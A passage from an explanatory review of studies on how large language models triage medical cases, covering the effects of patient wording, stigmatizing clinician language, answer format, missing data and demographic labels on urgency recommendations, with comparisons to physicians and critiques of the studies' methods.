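Five emergency physicians each independently judged the urgency of 667 of the cases. The rest kept the labels from their original sources. The team tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which are more recent than those in the other studies of real posts. Developers have since released newer models.

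When the models had to choose a triage level, their average accuracy was 61.1% on Reddit posts, 59.6% on the vignettes that Kopka and colleagues used for comparison, and 72.2% on a newer set written by clinicians. So clinician-written cases are not always easier for the models than Reddit posts. Average accuracy was highest, at 79.4%, on a set of chatbot conversations, but three-quarters of the clear cases in that set were emergencies, which the models rarely missed.

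Strong models did much better than weak ones on Reddit posts. Claude Opus 4.7 got 85.1% of the posts right, almost the same as its 85.3% across all sources, while Llama 3.3 got 37.2%. A hospital using a strong recent model may therefore see a smaller drop in accuracy on lay text than the average across models suggests.

These scores exclude 133 of the 362 Reddit posts because physicians disagreed too much to settle on a level. A model's answer to such a post can't simply be marked right or wrong, and a benchmark of clear cases is little help in predicting how the model will respond.

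### What patients leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people had to decide for themselves what to tell the model, whereas even a real post gives it a finished description. The team gave 1,298 adults in the UK detailed scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

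When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the right course of action, but worse at naming conditions.

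In the transcripts, the three models named a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of conversations. So roughly 26 points of the 60-point fall from 94.9% to 34.5% had happened by the end of the conversation. The other 34 arose because people didn't include the model's suggestion in their answers. Only the first 26 points concern what a model does with lay text.

In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message was incomplete, and in 9 of those the missing details never came up. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

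Two other participants wrote to GPT-4o about the same headache, caused by bleeding around the brain. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistent treatment of very similar messages, but it is better evidence that the first person left out a key symptom than that the model is sensitive to wording. The advice to lie down was still poor, because both people mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also mean meningitis.

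The team repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A model told to sound like a patient may reproduce the style of a lay message without omitting the information a real patient would leave out. This is a reason for caution about any study that uses patient text written by a model, including the rewrites by Gourabathina and colleagues.

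People may also leave out more when they think a machine is reading. Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to write a report of a headache or flu-like symptoms, telling some that an AI chatbot would read it and others that a physician would. A language model whose ratings physicians had validated rated the reports for the chatbot as less suitable for judging urgency. The chatbot reports averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for those written for the physician. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) adds that the effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

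A difference of 27 characters is only about five words, but that is enough for a detail such as "it came on suddenly". The researchers suspect that people expect a machine to overlook what is particular about their case and so see less point in describing it. They didn't test whether the poorer reports led to worse triage. Still, the result suggests that forum posts, which people write for doctors, may be more informative than the messages a chatbot receives, so even tests on such posts could be too optimistic.

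### ChatGPT Health and symptoms played down

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. The team ran the test in January 2026, days after the chatbot's release. Clinicians wrote 30 cases, each in one version with measurements and examination findings and one without. The team made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that played the symptoms down. This produced 960 answers, which used the four triage levels that AcuityBench later adopted.

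The result that drew most attention was that ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). All 64 concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the team added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, the model sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. The 51.6% therefore applies to two conditions whose danger depends on how they develop, not to emergencies in general.

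In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with the remark that played symptoms down and 3.3% of answers without it (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). None of the other three factors had a significant effect. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, the remark did not increase undertriage. The rate was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

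The harm in the borderline cases was also limited, since only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level that physicians accepted. As with a dismissive referral letter, somebody else's opinion can sway the assessment when the facts leave room for doubt, but in this test it didn't outweigh clear signs of illness. "Probably nothing" in the flank pain message might have the same effect, although the man is describing himself and may know better than a bystander how ill he feels.

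Removing the measurements had a larger effect than the remark, and without normal results the model usually erred on the side of caution. Among patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health sent 34.4% to a doctor when it had measurements and 95.3% when it had only symptoms and history. Measurements didn't help in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The model undertriaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 answers with lab results and in none without them, apparently because it treated some of the stable readings as reassuring.

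In the published peer review, a reviewer objected that consumers write long, unstructured messages, unlike these vignettes. The team replied that clean information is the best case, so real error rates are probably no lower than those in the test. This is plausible when real messages leave out facts. But a real user can answer a follow-up question, and the test's prompt told the model to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask for more information.

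### When the answer has to be a letter

The prompt also required a single letter from A to D as the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that such requirements produced much of the reported failure. In their first experiment, they gave five models their own asthma case 25 times with lettered options and 25 times with free-text answers. With lettered options, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended emergency care every time in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

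In an early version of the paper, the team concluded from this experiment that natural conversation corrects triage errors. They have since withdrawn that as a general claim because a second experiment suggested the opposite. The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes and six models, and varied the wording and the answer format separately. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might tell it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced.

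| Wording | Answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This is the closest the literature comes to a paired-wording test of lay language. Across all 60 vignettes, putting the same facts in the patient's wording had only a small average effect. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the model answered with a letter and lowered it by 1.9 points when the model answered in prose. The comparison is imperfect because the original vignettes were already in the first person, though with a precision few patients would manage, and because the original prompt asked for an explanation that the letter format ruled out.

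On the four emergency vignettes, the format mattered more than the wording. Switching from a letter to free text raised undertriage by 19 points with the original wording and by 29 points with the patient's. Switching from the original wording to the patient's raised it by 4 points in a letter and by 15 points in free text. Because there were only four vignettes, another set could produce quite different figures.

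Missing measurements also mattered in this experiment. When models answered the patient-style messages in free text, accuracy was 84.7% for cases with objective data and 72.6% for those with symptoms alone. Without the objective data, undertriage judgments rose from 34 to 103, while overtriage rose only from 76 to 94. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer stayed the same even after the numbers supporting it were removed. A patient with known diabetes could usually check his glucose, so a message without a reading is an odd test of how a model handles ketoacidosis.

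The undertriage in free text was milder than the term suggests. Every undertriaged answer on the emergency vignettes counted as level C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scale has no level for, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

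Clinicians may disagree about whether such an answer is good enough. The physician who audited the sample for Fraile Navarro and colleagues judged level C appropriate and safe for the asthma patient. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026), a related study of open-weight models, the clinician thought another answer about the same patient put off the decision, and that the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation.

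The softening is not peculiar to these vignettes. Linzmayer and colleagues had all 12 models respond to each case twice, once by choosing a level and once in ordinary conversation, where a judge model inferred the level. When the two answers differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. The table shows results for the 527 cases with one clear answer:

| Model | Correct: chosen level | Correct: conversation | Undertriage: chosen level | Undertriage: conversation |
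|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 71.9% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 76.7% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 61.9% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats, but in conversation its undertriage doubled and its overtriage fell from 14.2% to 4.9%. The gentler tone is often an improvement for patients with minor problems, but in emergencies the models commonly opened with advice to call a doctor or go to urgent care and only later listed the reasons to go to the emergency department.

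Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a conditional answer a reasonable first reply, since a clinician would also ask the patient to check something before deciding. But this works only if the patient reads to the end, checks the right thing and writes back. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues often failed to use a correct suggestion already on their screen. A nurse who receives only a triage level from the model never sees the conditional wording, but a patient alone with a chatbot may act on the first sentence of its answer.

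## How large is the effect beside clinicians' reactions and beside race or sex?

If a rewrite lowers a model's accuracy by ten points, how serious that is depends on how doctors respond to the same text. The rewrite may have made the case less clear if their answers change as much, but if their answers stay the same, the model is reacting to something that doctors ignore. Another useful comparison is the effect of changing the patient's stated race or sex, which most audits of medical AI have varied instead of the wording.

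### Doctors and models on the same rewrites

*Sense and Sensitivity* has the most data on the first comparison. Its 6,232 scenarios come from 1,954 cases, each with up to four rewrites. Two rewrites change the tone, making the patient sound more colorful or more uncertain, and two swap or remove the patient's gender. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, read 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each one, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians and five models answered yes or no to whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they need a test or referral.

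The correct answer for every version of a case was the majority vote of the three physicians who had read the original. On the originals, GPT-4o matched that vote 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. The team rewrote the tone only of text in a patient's voice, meaning Reddit posts and messages from invented cancer patients. The table gives accuracy on the Reddit posts, averaged over the three questions:

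| Reader | Original | Colorful | Uncertain | Gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% | 57.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 70.3% |

Both the physicians and the models reacted to tone. After the colorful rewrite, the physicians lost about 5 points and Llama lost about as many, while GPT-4o lost about 10 and Qwen lost 14.

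The physicians' 5-point loss is probably an overestimate, because their own votes on the originals decided what counted as correct. With three voters and two possible answers, at least two voters always match the majority, so three physicians who tossed coins would score 75% on the originals, on average. Different physicians read the rewrites, and they would average 50% if they also tossed coins. Real physicians agree far more than coins do, but some of their loss would still appear if the rewrites were exact copies of the originals. The models' answers did not help decide what was correct, so the real gap between GPT-4o and the physicians is probably wider than 5 points. A second panel reading the unchanged text would have shown how much wider.

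The team also did a separate analysis of the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. Averaged over all four rewrites, the physicians' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Llama lost 3.5 and MedGemma lost 1.3. DeepSeek and Qwen lost much more, at 14.2 and 13.0 points. The physicians' figure means little because the team chose cases where their majority answer hadn't changed. The models' losses are more informative because a change in medical content is less likely to explain them. With the colorful rewrite alone, GPT-4o lost about 5 points on these cases, roughly half its loss on all cases.

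This selection removed between 9% of cases and 27%, depending on the question and the rewrite, with the most removed for self-management after the colorful rewrite. So the physicians' collective answer also changed fairly often, though nobody can tell how much of this was a reaction to tone rather than ordinary disagreement between two panels.

The uncertain rewrites led models to recommend more care in some cases and less in others. In one case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a "somewhat spicy" lunch. The rewrite changed this to "possibly spicy" and added a few other hedges. All five models then recommended a test or referral that they had not recommended before, and that the physicians considered unnecessary for either version. In another case, a cancer patient had found swallowing painful for a week. The rewrite included a question about whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment,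 and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and tests, although the physicians wanted both.

These numbers may not apply directly to a hospital today, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and GPT-4o wrote the rewrites. The team gave it examples to imitate, including "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?", which few patients would write. A doctor can easily ignore a misplaced "really", but might react more to a message from someone who is actually frightened.

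### Too much care or too little?

The models that Huang and colleagues tested recommended less care when given stigmatizing notes. *The Medium is the Message*, the earlier experiment with rewritten patient messages, also found some shift toward less care. *Sense and Sensitivity* seems to find the opposite problem: the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewrites often made this worse.

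Much of the apparent conflict comes from different reference points. Huang and colleagues compared each model with its own answers to the neutral note, whereas the newer benchmark compares models with physicians. Suppose physicians would see 60 of 100 patients, and a model recommends a visit for 80 of them after neutral notes and 74 after stigmatizing ones. With stigmatizing notes, the model still recommends 14 more visits than the physicians would, but 6 fewer than with neutral notes. If some of those 6 patients needed to be seen, the model is recommending too many visits overall while also missing some patients who need one.

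Reference points don't explain everything. The same research group ran both experiments on rewritten messages, and both used Reddit posts and cancer patients' messages, yet the rewrites pushed the models toward less care in one and often toward more unnecessary care in the other. The two experiments used different models and different systems to write the rewrites. The answer format may also matter. The newer benchmark required a direct yes or no, while the older experiment used a second model to extract the recommendation from a reply. The dispute over ChatGPT Health showed that such choices can change a triage result considerably. For now, it seems safer to expect that a change of tone will make a model's advice less reliable than to predict which way the advice will move.

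Neither the benchmark nor its predecessor, MedPerturb, used stigmatizing notes. They included colorful language from patients, which is different from a doctor writing that a patient "claims" to be in pain. It is therefore still unknown whether models react to stigmatizing notes more strongly than doctors do.

### Medical students and AI-written summaries

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med) with 36 US medical students, who have less experience than clinicians. The students answered the same three questions about 800 texts, with three students reading each text. The team concluded that gender and style rewrites affected the models more than the students, but that AI-written summaries and conversations affected the students more.

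The first conclusion rests on a measure called mutual information:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here, a is the answer to the original text, b is the answer to the rewrite, and P is the share of cases with a given answer or pair of answers. The sum runs over the four possible pairs of yes and no answers. MI is high when knowing the first answer helps predict the second, and the team treats a high value as a sign of stable judgment.

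The trouble is that a reader who almost always gives the same answer gets a low score, however stable that answer is. In this invented example, both readers judge 100 patients twice:

| Reader | "Yes" to self-management, original | Answers that change after the rewrite | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 of 100 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Student | 50 of 100 | 20 (10 each way) | 0.28 |

The student changes a fifth of the answers and still scores twice as high as the model, which changes none. MedPerturb is similar, in that the models almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended a test or referral, which may partly explain their low scores. The accuracy figures in the newer benchmark don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that some models react to tone more than clinicians do.

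The result about summaries may matter more to hospitals. To produce the summaries, one copy of GPT-4 played a doctor and asked short questions, and another played the patient. The patient answered each question in one sentence of lay language, using only facts from the original vignette. GPT-4 then turned the answers into a third-person summary. Students who read the summaries recommended self-management over 30% more often than those who read the originals, and tests or referrals 20% less often. They also agreed with each other less. The models' average recommendations barely changed.

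Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may hide clinical information, or that models may be better than people at reading text written by models. The first explanation is very plausible, because anything the simulated doctor didn't ask about could drop out of the case. If so, the students were reacting to missing facts as well as to new wording. The models' decisions may also have been stable partly because the models ordered tests for nearly everyone. A hospital that used a model to check whether AI summaries preserve the right treatment decisions could therefore miss a change that affects the clinicians who read the summaries.

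### Wording against stated identity

Huang and colleagues repeated every note with 128 combinations of personal details, so they could directly compare the effects of wording and demographics. Stigmatizing language affected both treatment and attitudes much more than name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. They conclude that the newest models are fairly robust to explicit personal details, and that the main route for bias is shifting to how clinicians describe patients.

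That conclusion goes somewhat further than the comparison allows. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so the team varied race in only three of the four conditions. A stigmatizing note could also contain up to 21 altered phrases, some of which changed facts, whereas stating a patient's race takes one word. The result is good evidence that a heavily stigmatizing note matters more than a demographic label, but weaker evidence that a single word such as "claims" does.

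Two of the triage experiments had similar results. Jarrett's team found no consistent harmful shifts when they added the patient's race, and framing had more influence than demographic cues in the rheumatology referrals.

The ranking is less clear in *Sense and Sensitivity*. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4o lost 5 points from swapping the patient's gender and 10 from the colorful rewrite. But Llama lost 8 from the gender swap and only 5 from the rewrite, and DeepSeek also lost more from the swap. Whether tone or gender matters more seems to depend on the model, at least in that generation.

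### Same headache, different diagnosis

The largest demographic effect comes from a very small experiment. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models one description of a patient with a two-week headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the stated age and sex changed. Each model answered 30 times per version and chose between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often it chose the emergency department:

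| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

Claude sent nearly every 25-year-old man to the emergency department but almost no women of that age. At age 65, no model showed a difference between men and women. Average severity ratings were between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every group, so the models didn't rate the young women's symptoms as mild.

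Wong proposes that the models first settle on a diagnosis and then choose the urgency that goes with it. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. In young women, doctors often suspect idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises without a tumor or other visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and most of the women affected are of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it through outpatient clinics, while a possible tumor calls for an urgent scan. Gemini diagnosed IIH in all its answers about women aged 25 and 38, in 27% of its answers about 38-year-old men, and in none about 65-year-olds.

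This fits with the gap disappearing with age, but the diagnosis can't fully explain the gap. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of its answers about 38-year-old women and still recommended the emergency department in all of them. Gemini mentioned a possible mass in 87% of its answers about younger women and never recommended the emergency department. Because the models gave the diagnosis and the recommendation in the same answer, the experiment can't show that one caused the other. Asking for the urgency alone, or supplying the same diagnosis for both sexes, would test Wong's explanation more directly.

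Sex is relevant to the diagnosis here, so some difference in the models' reasoning is legitimate. The difference in urgency is harder to defend, since IIH can permanently damage eyesight and a woman with these symptoms can also have a tumor. But many of the answers that sent women to a doctor's appointment described the need as urgent, and the three options did not include "see an eye specialist today". Wong didn't ask any clinicians, so we don't know whether the men's rates or the women's were closer to good practice. We also can't tell from one symptom description how often such gaps occur in other illnesses.

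### A small racial gap that rarely reverses

Racial gaps in triage are usually much smaller, but they can be very consistent. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied teams of AI agents using 120 real emergency cases, each with one word inserted for the patient's race, as in "a 47-year-old Black male". Five copies of a model assessed each case independently, exchanged responses over two rounds and then produced a joint decision. The researchers tested five open models and four ways for the copies to communicate, running each of the 20 combinations three times.

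In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for patients labeled Black than for the same patients labeled White, and in the other three there was no difference. None of the four ways of communicating removed the gap, and models differed in which one had the widest gap.

The average gap was only 0.02 to 0.07 of an ESI level, depending on the combination. For example, when every copy of the Qwen model could read all the others' answers, the Black version got the more urgent level in 23 of 360 comparisons and the White version in 6. The net difference is 17 comparisons, or about 5 in 100, typically by one level each. The 60 runs are not independent confirmations because they reused the same 120 cases, but they do show that chance is an unlikely explanation for the direction of the gap.

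It is less clear which label causes the difference. In nearly all combinations, patients labeled Hispanic or Asian also received more urgent levels than those labeled White. The label "White" may lower urgency rather than the others raising it, but comparing two labels can't show which is happening. The models' explanations don't help either, because in a rerun where two of the models gave reasons, none of the 1,983 rationales behind differing decisions mentioned race.

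Older models showed a larger gap in the same direction. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, varied race and sex in emergency records from the same source as Wang's. Race had a statistically significant effect in five of seven models. GPT-4o-mini gave Black men an average level of 2.58 and White men 3.05, a gap of 0.46 that shrank to 0.16 when the team asked for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant effect of race or sex.

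The direction is surprising because human triage has tended to err the other way. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), another audit by Young and Matthews, cites a matched comparison in which Black patients received less urgent triage scores and waited longer than White patients. So these models aren't simply reproducing the racial pattern in human triage. But with stigmatizing language, models and trainees err in the same direction.

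Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is harmful even though it seems to favor a disadvantaged group, because urgent places are limited and race is no reason to give a patient one. Their argument is fair, but a 0.05-level shift probably does little harm to most patients. The shift matters most for patients near a boundary between two levels.

### Why the studies disagree about demographics

One reason is that some tests can't detect a shift toward more urgency. Jarrett's experiment always added the detail to the patient who later deteriorated. If "Black" makes a model rate someone as more urgent, adding it would therefore cause helpful switches rather than harmful ones. Finding no consistent harmful shifts from race is thus compatible with the gap Wang and colleagues found.

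A patient's sex could also matter more in some of these cases than in others. Three of the four notes that Huang and colleagues used state an established diagnosis, and the fourth gives the diagnosis the patient suspects. Wong's case describes only symptoms, and their most likely cause depends on the patient's age and sex. Wang and colleagues swapped the sex of 118 patients in cases chosen because sex shouldn't affect the decision, and found no gap in the final triage decisions of the one model they tested. Sex may have a large effect mainly when it changes which disease the model rates as most likely.

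Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both Huang and colleagues' experiment and Wong's. It showed little sensitivity to demographics in one experiment and a 90-point gap between young men and women in the other. So the disagreement over sex can't be explained by newer models being less sensitive to demographic labels in general, although the results from Lee and colleagues might suggest that they are.

Finally, an effect can be large for one patient and small on average. In the admission notes that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, stigmatizing terms were 0.67 percentage points more common for Black patients than for White patients. Even if every note with such a term lowered the patient's urgency by a full ESI level, which is probably too pessimistic, the average difference between the two groups would be 0.0067 levels, less than the smallest gap that Wang and colleagues measured. A race label, by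 contrast, can affect every patient whose record states their race, but for a patient whose note says he is "drug seeking", the wording could matter far more than the label.

The two effects may also partly cancel out in an average. A race label might make a model treat Black patients as slightly more urgent, while wording that casts doubt on the patient, which is more common in their notes, makes it treat some of them as less urgent. A hospital could then see similar average triage levels for Black and White patients, even though patients whose doctors doubted them would still wait longer.

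## Why does wording move a model, and when is the shift an error?

A model may be right to rate a patient as less urgent after reading "claims to have". Clinicians sometimes have good reasons for doubt, so a phrase that expresses doubt could help predict how the patient will do. To call the shift an error, we need to know how much the phrase should have changed the rating.

### What counts as an error

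A model's judgment depends on two inputs:

J = f(F, W)

F stands for the facts in the note, such as the vital signs and the symptoms, and W for the wording. J is the judgment, for example an estimated risk, averaged over repeated runs so that random variation drops out. If Wₙ is neutral wording and Wₛ is stigmatizing wording, the wording effect is the average difference across cases with the facts held fixed:

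Wording effect = average of [f(F, Wₛ) − f(F, Wₙ)]

When the stigmatizing version also changes the facts, from F to F*, the measured difference has two parts:

f(F*, Wₛ) − f(F, Wₙ) = [f(F*, Wₛ) − f(F, Wₛ)] + [f(F, Wₛ) − f(F, Wₙ)]

The first bracket is the effect of the changed facts, and the second is the wording effect. Many experiments so far measure only the sum. Suppose a stigmatizing note lowers a patient's priority score by 5 points, but also adds that he used heroin today, which by itself would raise the score by 3. The wording effect is then −8, larger in size than the measured change of −5.

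This definition doesn't specify what the difference should be. The difference should be zero if the wording carries no information about the patient. But a phrase can be evidence even when it states no new fact, because the writer, unlike the model, saw the patient.

Take 1,000 patients with the same recorded facts, of whom 100 later deteriorate, so the risk before anyone considers the phrase is 10%. The right estimate for a patient whose note contains the phrase depends on how common it is in each group (all numbers invented):

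| How common the phrase is among those who deteriorate | Deteriorate, with phrase | Stay stable, with phrase | Risk given the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 20/200 = 10% |
| Half as common | 10 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 10/190 = 5.3% |
| Twice as common | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 40/220 = 18.2% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. If the phrase is half as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who don't, the odds halve to 1 to 18, which is a risk of 1/19, or 5.3%.

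A model makes an error if it lowers its risk estimate because of a phrase that is equally common among patients who deteriorate and those who don't. It also makes an error if the phrase justifies a lower estimate but the model lowers it too much. For example, going from 10% to 2% cuts the odds from 1:9 to 1:49, which is justified only if the phrase is about 18% (9/49) as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who don't.

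This comparison needs to be between patients with the same facts. Suppose clinicians use the phrase mostly about young people, who rarely deteriorate. The phrase would predict low risk in a raw count, but the model already has the patient's age, so lowering the estimate again because of the phrase would count age twice. Evidence about one question also doesn't carry over to another. Even if "insists" did predict a low risk of deterioration, it wouldn't follow that the patient is in less pain.

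### Do stigmatizing words predict what happens to patients?

Stigmatizing terms may be associated with higher risk, since Himmelstein and colleagues found more of them in notes on patients with more severe diabetes. But a model can often get information about severity from the rest of the record, so this finding doesn't show what the words add to its prediction.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *People Talking and AI Listening*, tested this more directly with intensive care notes. Under their two rival hypotheses, deleting stigmatizing words should make a model's predictions worse if the words carry information about who will die, or better if the words are noise.

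The team used 566,597 notes from a Boston hospital and trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, to predict whether a patient would die during the stay. They trained it from scratch, so it had none of an LLM's general knowledge. About 21% of the notes contained a word on their list of stigmatizing terms, but the list includes neutral words such as "compliant", "adherence" and "narcotics". The F1 score in the table combines how many of a model's predictions are right with how many cases it catches:

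| Where the team deleted the words | Measure | Words kept | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the test notes | Deaths correctly predicted | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Only in the test notes | F1 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Before training, notes from the whole stay | F1 | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Before training, notes from the first 24 hours | F1 | 64.2% | 64.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the words are noise. The first row supports this conclusion, since deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference. But the improvements were small, and the model did not improve with notes from the first day, which are closest to what a triage system would have. When the team deleted the words before training on notes from the whole stay, overall recall (the share of cases the model identified) also fell, from 66.7% to 64.4%.

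The team also tried deleting only the listed words written by clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues. In both sets of notes, F1 was about 0.4 points higher than after deleting every listed word. If the remaining words were pure noise, keeping them shouldn't help. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the results are consistent with some listed words slightly predicting death and others not predicting it.

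One of their examples shows how a word can move a model's estimate in the wrong direction. A man had fallen down some steps and lost consciousness, and "when he aroused he was very combative." The model put his risk of death at 48.2%, just under the threshold for predicting death. With "combative" hidden, the estimate rose to 59.8%, and the man died. Himmelstein and colleagues list "combative" as stigmatizing, but after a head injury, agitation can be a sign of brain injury. The word would make a doctor more concerned, but it lowered the model's estimate.

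Liu and colleagues also argue that stigmatizing words contribute to racial gaps. Their strongest evidence comes from the first-day notes, where the model's F1 was 2.97 points lower for Black patients than for White patients, and deleting the words before training shrank the gap to 0.05 points. A second test gives weaker support. Adding the sentence "Pt is an African American" to every test note lowered the share of deaths the model caught by 5.7 points, compared with 0.3 points for "Pt is a Caucasian". When the added sentence also mentioned a history of drug abuse, the losses were 9.8 and 5.0 points. The extra phrase hurt predictions for both groups but did not widen the gap between them (4.8 points instead of 5.3).

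### How past records can teach the wrong lesson

Liu and colleagues note that death is a more objective outcome than a clinician's assessment of the patient. Other outcomes are easier for a hospital to miss, and a model trained on them may learn something false.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have a doubting phrase in their notes, and the phrase is unrelated to risk. Of those 200, 20 deteriorate, as do 80 of the other 800. But staff take the 200 less seriously and send more of them home. Ten of the 20 get worse at home or end up at another hospital, so the first hospital never records their deterioration. In its records, only 5% of patients with the phrase (10 of 200) deteriorate, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on these records would learn to associate the phrase with half the risk. It would also appear accurate when tested on more records from the same hospital, so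 even an outcome-grounded test can miss this error.

Undertreatment can distort the numbers in the other direction. If the 200 patients get worse care and 30 of them deteriorate as a result, the phrase is associated with a 15% risk. A model that learned this would rate such patients as more urgent, which might get them seen sooner. The prediction would be correct, but the extra risk would come from the hospital's worse care rather than from anything about the patients.

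A model learns a more harmful lesson if it is trained on what clinicians decided instead of what later happened to the patients. If doctors have given weaker pain treatment to patients they doubt, a model trained to imitate them will learn that weaker treatment is correct for those patients. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which an algorithm used past healthcare costs to estimate how much care people needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier.

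Diagnosis codes can have the same problem as free text. In Doximity's *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?*, the palliative care physician Lindsey Ulin writes that clinicians disproportionately assign the billing code for "noncompliance" to Black patients with public insurance whose diabetes is under control. A model that relies on this code would classify these patients as noncompliant despite their controlled blood sugar.

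A cue can also be informative on average and still favor one group. Zhang found that GPT-4o-mini rated patients as more urgent if they had arrived by ambulance. That is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but in the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive by ambulance. The model could therefore give White patients a small advantage without using their race.

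### What could cause the wording effect?

There are several plausible explanations for why models respond to wording. No published study appears to have examined a model's internal activity while it read matched neutral and stigmatizing notes, so none of the explanations is established for the wording effect itself. Each has some evidence from related tasks:

| Proposed cause | What experiments have shown | What is still conjecture |
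|---|---|---|
| Associations learned from human text | Some models link Black patients with drug use and violence | Similar associations make "claims" or "noncompliant" lower the recommended care |
| Race inferred from the wording | Software can recover race from notes that don't state it, and can repeat biased treatment | This explains the difference between two paired notes |
| Reaction to a word whatever its sense | Opposite phrases can shift an answer the same way | The model ignores what the phrase means |
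| Deference to an earlier clinician | Models adopt wrong answers more often when a physician endorses them | A doubting phrase works like such an endorsement |

The causes could also work together, and different models may respond to wording for different reasons.

### Associations learned from human text

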